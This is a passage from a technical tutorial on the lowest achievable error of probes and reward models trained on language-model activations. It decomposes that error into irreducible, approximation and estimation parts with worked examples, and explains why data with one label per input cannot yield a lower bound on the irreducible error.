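# Estimating the lowest achievable error of a probe or reward model, and what the gap to it proves

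## The best possible predictor and the parts of a probe's error

A neural network computes its output through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are its activations, or hidden states, and a probe is a predictor trained on them while the network stays fixed. Most probes are small. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the target is yes or no, a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) usually maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. A reward model is a larger predictor that scores a language model's responses, after training on ratings or on people's choices between two responses.

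Probes and reward models are both predictors, which take an input X and return a guess f(X) at a target Y. Training picks a predictor from a function family, such as all linear functions of the activations or all neural networks of a given size, rather than from all possible predictors.

Suppose a language model is halfway through a maths problem. Let X be its activations at that point, and let Y be 1 if the finished solution ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. The model chooses each next word partly at random, so two continuations of the same text can end differently. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes on such activations from two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They define the value of a partial solution as the probability that a continuation from it succeeds. They estimate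 this value with rollouts, in which the model finishes the same partial text several times, and take the share of right answers. If the true value is 0.7, no predictor can do better than a probe that outputs 0.7. That probe still misses every outcome, by 0.3 when the answer is right and by 0.7 when it is wrong.

### Why the conditional mean has the smallest squared error

Take all the cases that share one input x. A predictor has to give them all the same number, c. Write m(x) for the average target among these cases, the conditional mean. For each case,

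$$Y - c = (Y - m(x)) + (m(x) - c),$$

and squaring both sides gives

$$(Y-c)^2 = (Y-m(x))^2 + 2\,(m(x)-c)\,(Y-m(x)) + (m(x)-c)^2.$$

Averaging over the cases turns the first term on the right into Var(Y | X = x), the variance of Y at that input. The last term is the same for every case, so averaging doesn't change it. The cross term in the middle is the constant 2(m(x) − c) times Y − m(x). It averages to zero because m(x) is the mean of Y over these cases, and deviations from a mean average to zero.

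What remains is the variance plus (m(x) − c)², which is smallest when c = m(x). Setting c = f(x) and averaging over all inputs gives the identity on which everything later depends:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(f) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)] + \mathbb{E}[(m(X)-f(X))^2].$$

The first part, L\*, is the lowest error that any predictor with input X can achieve, and it does not depend on f. The second part is the excess error. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, start from this identity. Holler (2021), in *How many samples are needed to reliably approximate the best linear estimator*, sketches the proof geometrically. The leftover Y − m(X) is at right angles to every function of X, so the identity is Pythagoras's theorem.

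The cross term cancels only if the predictor is fixed without using the labels that score it. A probe fits some of the noise in its training labels, so on those labels Y − m(X) and m(X) − f(X) are correlated and the cross term is usually negative. This is how training error can fall below L\*. From here on, "error" means error on held-out data, which is data not used in training.

A probe can therefore be trained towards the true probabilities without anyone knowing them. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) train a probe to estimate the expected reward on a problem. They sample two attempts per problem during training and fit a linear regression from the internal states of one to the reward of the other, which is 0 or 1. Single rewards are very noisy targets, but squared error pulls the fit towards their mean. Subhnil and colleagues prove the matching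 result for log loss, the usual loss for yes-or-no targets. They show that the best possible probe trained on final outcomes outputs the average value of all partial solutions that share the same hidden states. That average equals the value of a particular partial solution only if the hidden states keep everything in the text that bears on the outcome.

### Two reasons for excess error

A family of predictors may not contain the conditional mean. Call its best member f\_F. Then

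$$\mathrm{MSE}(f) - L^* = [\mathrm{MSE}(f_F) - L^*] + [\mathrm{MSE}(f) - \mathrm{MSE}(f_F)].$$

The first bracket is the approximation error, the error added by restricting the search to this family. The second is the estimation error, the error added by using f, found with finite data, instead of f\_F. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet) separates out a further part, the optimisation error, which arises when training stops short of the best fit to the training data. Below, estimation error includes optimisation error.

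For linear functions without a sigmoid, the second bracket is a mean squared distance, E[(f\_F(X) − f(X))²]. If the best linear rule's residual were correlated with some linear function, adding a small multiple of that function would reduce the error, so the rule would not be the best. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives the general condition, which is that small steps from f\_F both towards and away from the fitted predictor must stay within the family. Sigmoid probes and neural networks do not meet this condition in general. For them the second bracket is only a difference between two errors, though it still cannot be negative.

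More labels shrink the estimation error. They don't change the approximation error, because f\_F is defined by the whole population rather than the sample. If a richer family contains the old one, its best member is at least as good, so the approximation error falls or stays the same. Neither change affects L\*, which changes only with the input or the target.

A richer family has more members that fit any given sample well by chance, and training cannot distinguish them from members that would also fit new data well. For linear regression, Holler calculates exactly how many examples are needed in an idealised case where inputs and noise are Gaussian. With M inputs, ordinary least squares needs M/ε + M + 1 examples (the first term rounded up) before its expected error comes within a fraction ε of the best linear rule's. A probe on 64 activations needs 705 examples to come within 10%. A probe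 on 4,096 activations, an ordinary width for a language model, needs 45,057. Real activations are not Gaussian, and most people who build probes add a penalty on large weights, which can considerably reduce the number of examples needed. Still, a few hundred or a few thousand labels is a small set by this measure, even for a linear probe.

In published comparisons, small neural networks sometimes predict better than linear probes and sometimes worse. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used both to predict a model's success from its activations before it had written anything. They scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guesswork. For a 3-billion-parameter coding model, the network scored far lower than the linear probe, 0.56 against 0.91. For GPT-OSS-20B, set to reason at length about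 maths, the network scored higher, 0.76 against 0.64. A network of modest width can copy any linear rule, so the best network is at least as good as the best linear probe. The network's low score on the coding model must therefore come from fitting, or from a test set with few successes in it, since that model solved only 14% of the problems. The GPT-OSS-20B result is better evidence about the two kinds of probe, because it at least suggests that the linear probe missed something.

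*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how easy it is to confuse the two parts. Its linear probes, trained on 600 examples per domain, had lower calibration error (the mismatch between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) than networks with one or two layers. The paper concludes that the relevant information is already largely linear. That may be true, but with 600 labels, estimation error alone could make a network do worse than a linear probe, even if the conditional mean is nonlinear.

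Many textbooks call the two parts bias and variance, but *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that bias and variance are similar to these parts, not identical. Bias concerns the average predictor over many training sets, and a penalty on large weights can keep that average away from f\_F no matter how good f\_F is.

### A worked example with three inputs

Suppose the input is a single activation that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the chance of a right final answer at those values is 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, respectively. If the target is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, these chances are its conditional mean m, and its variance at each input is m(1 − m).

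The best linear rule under squared error is 0.6 + 0.15 × activation. The intercept is the average of m, 0.6, because the activation averages zero. The slope is the average of activation times m, 0.1, divided by the average squared activation, 2/3. Suppose that training on a limited sample produced 0.70 + 0.15 × activation, which has the correct slope but the wrong intercept.

| Activation | Conditional mean m | Variance m(1 − m) | Best linear rule | Squared distance, m to best linear | Fitted rule | Squared distance, best linear to fitted |
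|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.0900 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.60 | **0.18** | 0.60 | **0.045** | 0.70 | **0.01** |

So L\* is 0.18, the approximation error is 0.045 and the estimation error is 0.01. The fitted rule's mean squared error is their sum, 0.235. Applying a sigmoid to the linear rule would not remove the approximation error, because a sigmoid preserves order and these chances go up and then down as the activation increases. Adding the square of the activation as a second input does remove it, because 0.9 + 0.15a − 0.45a² passes through all three points.

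With n labels spread evenly over the three inputs, the extra term raises the expected estimation error from 0.405/n for the straight line to 0.54/n for the curve. An estimation error of 0.01 is about what the line would have with 40 labels. The curve predicts better on average once there are more than three labels, because the line also has an error of 0.045 that more labels don't reduce. If the bend were slight enough to make that error only 0.001, with the same estimation errors, the curve would need more than 135 labels to predict better. With fewer than 135, the line would predict better despite being the wrong family.

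### The same quantities under other names

Mean squared error is called the Brier score when the target is 0 or 1 and the prediction is a probability. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) uses it to choose among probes, comparing each predicted probability with the outcomes of individual rollouts.

R² measures a predictor's mean squared error relative to the variance of the target: R² = 1 − MSE/Var(Y). If a share π of all cases succeeds, then Var(Y) = π(1 − π), which is also the error of a predictor that always outputs π. The highest possible R² is 1 − L\*/Var(Y), which is usually well below 1. In the example, even the best possible predictor has an R² of only 1 − 0.18/0.24 = 0.25.

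Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns medical researchers about the same mistake. He compares three populations in which half of all cases have the event. In the first, everyone's risk is one half; in the second, risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1; in the third, every risk is either 0 or 1. Predicting every risk exactly gives expected Brier scores of 0.25, one sixth and 0, respectively. Raw scores therefore cannot rank two probes tested on different sets of problems, even if both sets have the same share of right answers.

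Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to the actual outcome. Its minimum is the conditional entropy of Y given X, as *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (2020) notes, and for a 0/1 target that is the average of −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m). Classification error is the fraction of yes-or-no predictions that are wrong. Its minimum, the Bayes error R\*, is the average of min(m, 1 − m), because the best prediction is always the more likely outcome. No formula converts one of these minimums into another without the full distribution of m, but R\* does bound L\*. Since m(1 − m) lies between half of min(m, 1 − m) and the whole of it, L\* lies between R\*/2 and R\*. Devroye and colleagues use a case where every m is 0, 1/2 or 1, which makes L\* exactly half the Bayes error.

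| Predictor in the example | Mean squared error (Brier) | R² | Log loss | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.673 | 0.400 |
| Fitted linear rule | 0.235 | 0.021 | 0.679 | 0.400 |
| Best linear rule under squared error | 0.225 | 0.063 | 0.646 | 0.267 |
| Conditional mean | 0.180 | 0.250 | 0.536 | 0.267 |

The room left for improvement differs across the columns because it depends on the loss. The best linear rule has no classification error left to remove, since its predictions fall on the correct side of one half at all three inputs, even though one of them is off by 0.3. The fitted rule has lower squared error than the constant guess but higher log loss, because log loss penalizes the confident prediction of 0.85 more heavily.

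### The term that nobody observes

MSE(f) is easy to measure by running the probe on held-out cases and averaging the squared errors. With 10,000 independent cases, and labels and predictions both between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most 0.005. This calculation does not give L\*, and *Understanding Random Forests* (Louppe, 2014) notes that a test error may be little guide to how good a model is when the lowest attainable error is unknown.

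*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) probed a reasoning model at successive points on the way to its next intermediate answer. Accuracy peaked at 79%, close to the answer, and was about 10 points lower at the halfway mark. The outcome may be less settled halfway, so that any predictor would do worse there, in which case L\* is higher. Or the activations may already determine most of the outcome in a form that this probe could not extract, in which case the excess error is higher. The accuracy curve would look the same in both cases.

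The room for improvement in f is MSE(f) − L\*. Any other predictor g with the same input gives an upper bound on L\*, because L\* ≤ MSE(g). If g has a lower error than f, the room for improvement is at least MSE(f) − MSE(g), allowing for sampling noise. Showing that little room is left requires a lower bound on L\*, which trying more predictors can't provide because the next one might always do better. Repeated draws of the target for the same input can provide one, because they can be used to estimate Var(Y | X) directly. Devroye and colleagues show that with one label per input, no estimate of L\* can be trusted without further assumptions about the data.

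In the three-input example, the held-out error is 0.235 for the fitted rule and 0.240 for the constant guess. The fitted rule's excess error is 0.055, eleven times its improvement over the constant guess. Someone who knew only the two held-out figures might well decide that the activation is nearly useless.

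## Choosing the input, the target and the function family

L\* is the average of Var(Y | X), so it depends on both the input X and the target Y. Anyone who claims that a probe for "correctness" is close to the lowest achievable error has to specify which activations the probe gets and whether correctness means that an answer in the text is true, that the model's next attempt will succeed, or that a human grader will approve. Each choice has its own L\*, which is zero in some cases.

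### The text and the activations computed from it

Let T be the text that a model has read and A the activations that a probe takes from it. The model computes A from T, and several texts might produce the same A. By the law of total variance, the variance in a group is the average variance within its subgroups plus the variance of the subgroup means. If a group is all texts with the same activations, and each text is a subgroup, this becomes

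$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid A) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid T) \mid A] + \mathrm{Var}(m(T) \mid A).$$

Averaging over the activations gives

$$L^*(A) = L^*(T) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(m(T) \mid A)].$$

The last term cannot be negative, so L\* given the activations is at least L\* given the text. The two are equal exactly when texts with the same activations also have the same conditional mean of the target (ignoring exceptions of probability zero). This happens if no two texts share activations, or if texts that share activations differ only in ways that don't affect that mean.

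For example, suppose two texts are equally common, and the model succeeds with probability 0.9 on one and 0.5 on the other. With the text as input, L\* is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is 0.17. If both texts produce the same activations, the best prediction from the activations is 0.7 and L\* is 0.21. The extra 0.04 is the variance of the two probabilities.

*Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) states the inequality for a general loss, not just squared error, and for inputs degraded by noise, as long as the degraded input adds no information about the target once the original is known. "The text" must mean everything the model has processed, including its own output so far. Activations from halfway through an answer may well have a lower L\* than the question alone, because they also depend on the first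 half of the answer.

### Whether activations identify the text

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a language model almost surely gives distinct prompts distinct hidden states. The theorem concerns the final hidden state at the last token, in transformers of the usual kind, where each position depends only on itself and earlier ones. It has several conditions:

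- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- The network's components are real-analytic, which means very smooth. The activation functions in all 18 models that the paper surveys qualify, but the older ReLU function, which has a kink, does not.
- The starting weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of finitely many gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

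"Almost surely" means with probability one over the random starting weights.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' states as a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. So if one choice of weights gives the two prompts different states, almost all choices do. Such a choice is easy to construct, because an attention head can copy the first token on which the prompts differ into the last position. Random starting weights fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one. The same holds after each gradient step, because a step cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the result holds for all of them at once.

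Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the hidden states of 100,000 real prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart in the last layer but only 0.001 in the first. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of this result to the model's output probabilities, which would then identify the prompt too.

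Real activations have finite precision, and the theorem doesn't cover rounding. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) looked for exact collisions at each layer among prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. It found none at the models' normal 16-bit precision and none after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Collisions must also exist at 16 bits. A hidden state of this Llama model has 4,096 numbers, so it can take at most 2^65,536 values, and with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens there are more possible prompts than that once prompts exceed about 3,900 tokens. But nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and there is no evidence that two real texts would coincide.

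A probe usually gets much less than all the activations, and what it loses depends on the selection:

- **One token.** The state at the 50th token depends only on the first 50 tokens. Texts that diverge later share it in every layer. Only the last position depends on the whole text.
- **One layer.** For the last token, von Strauss proves that each layer separately either has a pair of prompts that collide for all weights or has no collisions for almost all weights. The embedding layer, before any attention, is of the colliding kind, because its last state depends on the last token and at most its position.
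- **Pooling.** Many probes average the states over all tokens. In models that bring in position only through attention, averaging the embeddings discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" become identical. Averages of deeper states are smooth functions of the weights again, so any two texts collide either for all weights or for almost none. Taking the maximum over tokens is not smooth, and the argument does not apply to it.

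### Three kinds of target

Some targets are facts that the text determines, such as whether it contains a negation, whether a sum in it is right, or which pieces are on a board after a list of moves. L\* given the text is then zero, and if the activations identify the text, L\* given the activations is zero too. In that case, all of a linear probe's error is excess error, even if it is the best linear probe and was trained on unlimited labels. The recorded labels can still have a nonzero L\*. If a labeller flips 5% of them at random, their L\* is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475.

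The target may instead be an outcome that the model samples after the text, such as whether a rollout succeeds. If the chance of success is v(T), then L\* given the text is the average of v(1 − v). The random choices that decide a rollout come after the text, so neither the text nor the activations contain them. Nikolaou and colleagues write that when probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing", which is right for facts about the text but not for these outcomes.

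Small changes in the definition of a sampled target can change L\* a great deal. If the success rate v is 0.7 for every text, L\* is 0.21 for a single rollout and 0.021 for the average of ten. For v itself, L\* is zero, because the text, the model and its sampling settings determine v. A probe with an excess error of 0.029 would have a mean squared error of 0.239 against single rollouts and 0.05 against averages of ten, though its predictions would be no better. L\* also falls to zero if the model samples at temperature zero, always taking its most likely next token, or if the seed of the random number generator is fixed, because the text then determines the outcome. The outcome may still be just as hard to predict as before.

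Reward models often have a third kind of target, the judgement of an annotator drawn from a population. Even the best model cannot predict from the text alone which annotator will judge it, so disagreement between annotators is part of L\*. L\* therefore depends on the population as well as the text, and may differ between crowd workers and doctors. Adding the annotator's identity to the input cannot raise L\* and may lower it.

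### Why an L\* of zero may be useless

An L\* of zero means that some function predicts the target perfectly. That function might recover the whole text from the activations and then work out the answer, and both steps can be infeasible.

Nikolaou and colleagues recover the prompt one token at a time, trying candidates until the hidden state matches. Their algorithm recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small. But it needs the states at every position, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method that uses only the last state to future work. With only that state, trying every 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 128,000 would take about 10^102 attempts. Even when the text is known, the target may be hard to work out, for example if it is whether a long proof is valid.

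For a fixed fact, L\* is also still zero when the probe's only input is a single randomly weighted sum of the activations, although nobody would expect to train a useful probe on that number. In exact arithmetic, the sum almost surely has a different value for each of finitely many texts, so it identifies the text.

**Parity** is a simple function that a linear probe can fail to detect. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. L\* is zero because the two bits together determine Y. But Y is 1 half the time whatever the value of either bit alone, so neither bit is correlated with Y. The best linear rule under squared error therefore has slopes of zero and always predicts one half. Its mean squared error is 0.25, the same as if it ignored the input. Using a sigmoid with log loss doesn't help, because the best prediction is still one half. A linear rule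 can reach 75% accuracy, though, since a straight line can classify three of the four combinations correctly. If the product of the bits is added as a third input, the linear rule x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals Y exactly. For the parity of n bits, products of up to n − 1 bits are also uncorrelated with Y, and a linear rule improves only when the product of all n is included.

A change of encoding can create this problem even if it loses no information. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of replacing the first of two stored bits with their parity. Recovering the first bit then requires taking the parity of the two stored bits, which a linear probe cannot do.

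Something similar seems to happen in a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which linear probes classified pieces as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. The move list determines both colour and ownership, so L\* given the moves is zero for both. A piece's colour is the parity of two bits: whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is black. If the network stores ownership linearly, a linear probe for colour will do poorly, and its low accuracy is weak evidence of what the activations contain.

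**Pseudorandom functions** are much worse, because a richer family does not help either. A pseudorandom function has a secret key and is easy to compute with that key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses, even on inputs the algorithm chooses. ("Efficient" means the running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the key.) Let Y be one output bit of such a function applied to the text. L\* is zero, because the text determines Y. But no efficient learner can predict Y on new texts noticeably better than chance, because it could then be used to distinguish the function from coin tosses. Cryptographers have not proved that pseudorandom functions exist, since a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but modern encryption relies on them.

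The obstacle here is the search for the key. A network of moderate size can compute the function if its weights contain the key, so the approximation error of that family is zero. With a 128-bit key, a standard counting bound shows that fewer than 1,000 labels would be enough, with 99% confidence, to find a function that is right on 90% of texts, but the search would have to go through up to 2^128 keys. The whole error of 0.25 is therefore estimation error, and nearly all of that is optimisation error.

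| Target | L\* | Best linear rule | Best network of moderate size | Network found by efficient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of two bits | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | Near 0 |
| Pseudorandom function of the text | 0 | About 0.25 | 0 | About 0.25 |
| Fair coin tossed after the text | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 at best |

With one label per text, no efficient procedure can tell the pseudorandom function from the coin, although L\* is 0 for the function and 0.25 for the coin. A second draw for the same texts would distinguish them immediately, because the pseudorandom label always repeats. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses such examples to argue for defining information relative to an observer's computing power, so that the same data can be random for one observer and structured for another.

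### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that depends on the function family as well as the input and target. Let V be a family of predictors that output probability distributions. Write f[X] for the distribution that f predicts from X, and f[∅] for the one it predicts without any input. The usable information from X to Y is

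$$I_{V}(X \to Y) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)] \; - \; \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}[-\log f[X](Y)].$$

The first term is the lowest log loss that the family can reach or approach without the input, and the second is the same quantity with the input. The family must also allow its members to ignore the input, so that having it never raises the lowest loss.

If V contains all functions, usable information is Shannon's mutual information. If the predictors in V output normal distributions with variance 1/2 and a mean linear in X, then −log f is the squared error plus a constant. Usable information then equals R² × Var(Y) for the best linear rule, which is how much that rule reduces the mean squared error. In the earlier three-input example, the reduction is 0.015 for the best linear rule and 0.06 for the best function of any kind. The difference, 0.045, is the approximation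 error.

Processing the input can never lower L\*, but it can raise usable information. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message contains everything in the original, but an ordinary language-processing model could predict almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations that encode a target in a highly nonlinear way. This is also why it makes sense to probe activations. L\* given the activations is never lower than L\* given the text, but a linear rule may do far better on activations than on raw tokens because the network has already done much of the computation.

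An improvement in a probe is weak evidence that a new input carries new information. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) proves that a probe can improve without any, using an input O that is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and a target whose chance of being 1 depends only on O². Given only O, a linear probe with a sigmoid can do no better than a constant prediction. Given O² as well, it becomes the best possible predictor, and its log loss falls by about 0.026. The lowest achievable loss, L\*, is the same with and without the extra input because O already determines O².

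Usable information depends on the best function in the family, even if training can't find it. For example, a pseudorandom target has a full bit of usable information for a family of networks large enough to hold the key that generates it. Someone deciding whether to replace a linear probe should therefore choose a family they could train, and compare its best member with their current probe. How much nonlinear probes gain in practice has to be measured.

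For a restricted family, one label per input is enough to estimate usable information. Xu and colleagues prove that if the log loss is bounded, the estimate from N labelled examples differs from the true value by at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on the richness of the family, and the second shrinks like 1/√N. For typical families, the first term shrinks at the same rate. The family of all functions is too rich for such a guarantee because, for any set of labels on distinct inputs, it contains a function that fits them perfectly.

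## Why one label per input cannot give a lower bound

Suppose that a researcher labels each of n different texts once and wants to show that L\* is above zero. Two very different processes could have produced the labels:

- **Coins.** Every label is a fresh flip of a fair coin.
- **A table.** Before the study, someone flipped one coin for every possible text and wrote the results in a table. The label of a text is its entry in the table, which never changes.

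With coins, the label's conditional mean is one half for every text, so L\* is 0.25. With the table, each text determines its label, so L\* is zero. But if no text occurs twice and the researcher has not seen the table, the sample in both cases consists of n different texts, each labeled by an independent fair coin flip. The samples therefore have the same distribution, and so does anything the researcher could calculate from them.

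Rollouts can come close to both cases. If a model solves every problem half the time, single rollouts with fresh random seeds are coin flips. If the software instead computes the seed from the prompt, every rerun of a prompt gives the same outcome, much like a table entry.

L\* can also lie between 0 and 0.25. Suppose the table contains success rates instead of labels, each 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance. A single label per text is still a fair coin flip, but L\* is now 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. This would happen if a model found half the problems easy and half hard, in a pattern nobody had discovered.

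Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, use coins and tables to prove a limit on how accurately the Bayes error can be estimated. The Bayes error is 1/2 with coins and 0 with a table. For any sample size and any estimation method, there is a distribution for which the expected error of the estimate is at least 1/4, or arbitrarily close to it. The same proof gives a limit of 0.125 for L\*, which is 0.25 with coins and 0 with a table. The distances from any estimate to those two values add up to at least 0.25, so their average is at least 0.125. Always answering 0.125 without using the data has the same worst-case error, because L\* for a yes-or-no target always lies between 0 and 0.25.

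An L\* of zero also doesn't guarantee that anyone could train a better probe. *The Structure Gap* (2026) calculates how well a learner can do on a random table with M equally likely entries. After N labelled examples, the probability that the learner hasn't seen a particular entry is (1 − 1/M)^N, and it can only guess the label of an unseen entry, with a 50% chance of being wrong. The expected classification error is therefore at least ½(1 − 1/M)^N, which is 0.4995 for a million entries and 1,000 examples. This bound holds even for learners with unlimited computing power, whereas the pseudorandom targets described earlier are hard only for efficient learners.

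### Confidence bounds that are almost always zero

A 95% lower confidence bound is a number calculated from the data that is at most L\* in at least 95% of samples. Call it assumption-free if this guarantee holds for every distribution of inputs and labels. Such a guarantee has to hold for every table. Since L\* is zero for a table, the bound can be positive in at most 5% of samples from any one table, and therefore in at most 5% of samples averaged over all tables. Samples from the coins have the same distribution as that average unless an input repeats. Writing α for the permitted failure rate, here 5%,

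$$P_{\text{coins}}(\text{bound} > 0) \;\le\; \alpha + P(\text{some input repeats}).$$

If inputs never repeat, the bound is positive at most 5% of the time even though the true L\* is 0.25, the highest possible value. A procedure that ignores the data and reports a positive number in a random 5% of cases does just as well.

*Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) uses an argument that extends the result from fair coins to any distribution whose inputs never repeat. We draw a very large number N of labelled examples from the distribution and treat them as the whole population. Every input in this new population has exactly one label, so its L\* is zero, and a valid 95% lower bound must be zero for at least 95% of samples from it. A sample of n from the new population is distributed like a sample from the original unless it includes the same example twice, which happens with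 probability at most n²/(2N). So the bound is positive on the original distribution with probability at most 0.05 + n²/(2N). For 1,000 labels and a population of a billion, the second term is 0.0005, and N can be arbitrarily large.

Inputs with one label each cannot confirm that the target varies in an orderly way with the activations, rather than like a random table. That assumption is reasonable and probably true of most targets of interest, but a lower bound on L\* that depends on it is only as well supported as the assumption.

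Grouping similar inputs until they repeat, by rounding the activations coarsely or replacing them with the topic of the problem, does not give a lower bound either. The variance of the labels within each group estimates L\* for the coarser input, which is at least as high as L\* for the full activations. If all texts go into a single group, the variance is about 0.25 whether the labels come from coins or from a table.

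### Consistent estimators and slow convergence

More data can eventually help. A consistent estimator of L\* converges to the true value as the sample grows, and some estimators are consistent for every distribution of a bounded target. One method trains a nearest-neighbour predictor, which averages the labels of the k nearest inputs, on half the data and measures its error on the other half. If k grows with the sample size but more slowly, the predictor approaches the conditional mean and its held-out error approaches L\*.

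What no estimator can offer is a guaranteed speed. Devroye and colleagues prove this in a theorem that they adapt from Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*. Take any sequence of estimators φ₁, φ₂, and so on, one for each sample size, and any sequence of positive numbers a₁, a₂, and so on that shrinks to zero, however slowly. Then there is a distribution, with whole numbers as inputs and 0 or 1 as labels, for which

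$$\mathbb{E}\,|\varphi_n - L^*| \ge a_n \quad \text{for infinitely many } n.$$

The original theorem is about the Bayes error. It also applies to L\* because the construction is the case mentioned earlier, where L\* is exactly half the Bayes error.

The theorem is compatible with consistency. Consistency means that some sample size is large enough for each distribution, while the theorem says that no schedule of sample sizes is large enough for all of them. With a million equally likely inputs, 10,000 labels contain about 50 pairs with matching inputs, enough to distinguish coins from a table. With a trillion inputs, 10,000 labels almost certainly contain no matching pair, and getting 50 pairs would take about 10 million labels.

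A single distribution can cause this problem repeatedly as the sample grows. Suppose its inputs come in blocks, each far larger and less probable than the one before, and the labels within a block are either all coin flips or all table entries. When a sample has enough repeated inputs to show which kind of labels one block has, it still has too few to show this for the next block. The probability of that undecided block determines how far the estimate can be from L\*. The blocks can be chosen so that this probability is as large as the sequence a₁, a₂, … requires at a suitable set of widely spaced sample sizes.

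In the train-and-test method, held-out error converges quickly to the predictor's true error for every distribution of a bounded target. But the predictor's true error can approach L\* slowly. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) report that in classification this approach can be arbitrarily slow for any learning rule. A learning curve that has flattened is therefore weak evidence about L\*. For example, on a random table with a billion entries, the squared error of the best possible learner is 0.25 to four decimal places after both 1,000 and 10,000 labels, but falls to about 0.09 after a billion.

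### Repeated inputs and the square of the sample size

A researcher may also want a confidence interval for the conditional mean at a particular input, such as the probability that a given partial solution will succeed. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied intervals that contain this probability for a share 1 − α of new inputs, whatever the distribution. She proved that if no single input has positive probability, such an interval must also contain the new label, which is 0 or 1, at least as often. This is because a researcher cannot tell from the sample whether it came from the large frozen population, where the conditional mean of each input is its label.

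An interval that usually has to reach 0 or 1 is wide unless the true probability is close to one of them. Barber's formula for the shortest possible average length does not depend on the sample size. For 95% intervals, it gives 0.95 if every input has a success probability of 0.5, and 0.92 if that probability is 0.7. If it is 0.01, the minimum length is 0.10, which is short but still ten times the probability being estimated.

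Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, filled in the cases between inputs that never repeat and inputs with only a few values. They measure the variety of inputs by the effective support size M, which is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together account for most of the probability. For noisy labels within a known range, the shortest possible average interval is proportional to

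$$\min\left\{\frac{M^{1/4}}{n^{1/2}},\; 1\right\}.$$

Intervals can therefore shrink towards zero only if M is well below n². Knowing the exact distribution of the inputs does not change this limit.

The square comes from counting pairs, as in the birthday problem. A sample of n inputs contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and if M inputs are equally likely, each pair matches with probability 1/M. So the expected number of matching pairs is about n²/(2M), which reaches one half when n is the square root of M. The table shows this for a million equally likely inputs, with constants omitted from the last column.

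| Labels n | Expected matching pairs | Chance of at least one | Scale of the shortest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 50 | Almost 100% | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | Almost 100% | 0.10 |

With 10,000 labels, a new input has a 99% chance of being absent from the sample, and yet an informative interval for its conditional mean is possible. Lee and Barber's method starts with a guess f at the conditional mean, such as a probe trained on other data. At every input x that has k labels, with k at least 2, it calculates

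$$(\bar y - f(x))^2 - \frac{s^2}{k},$$

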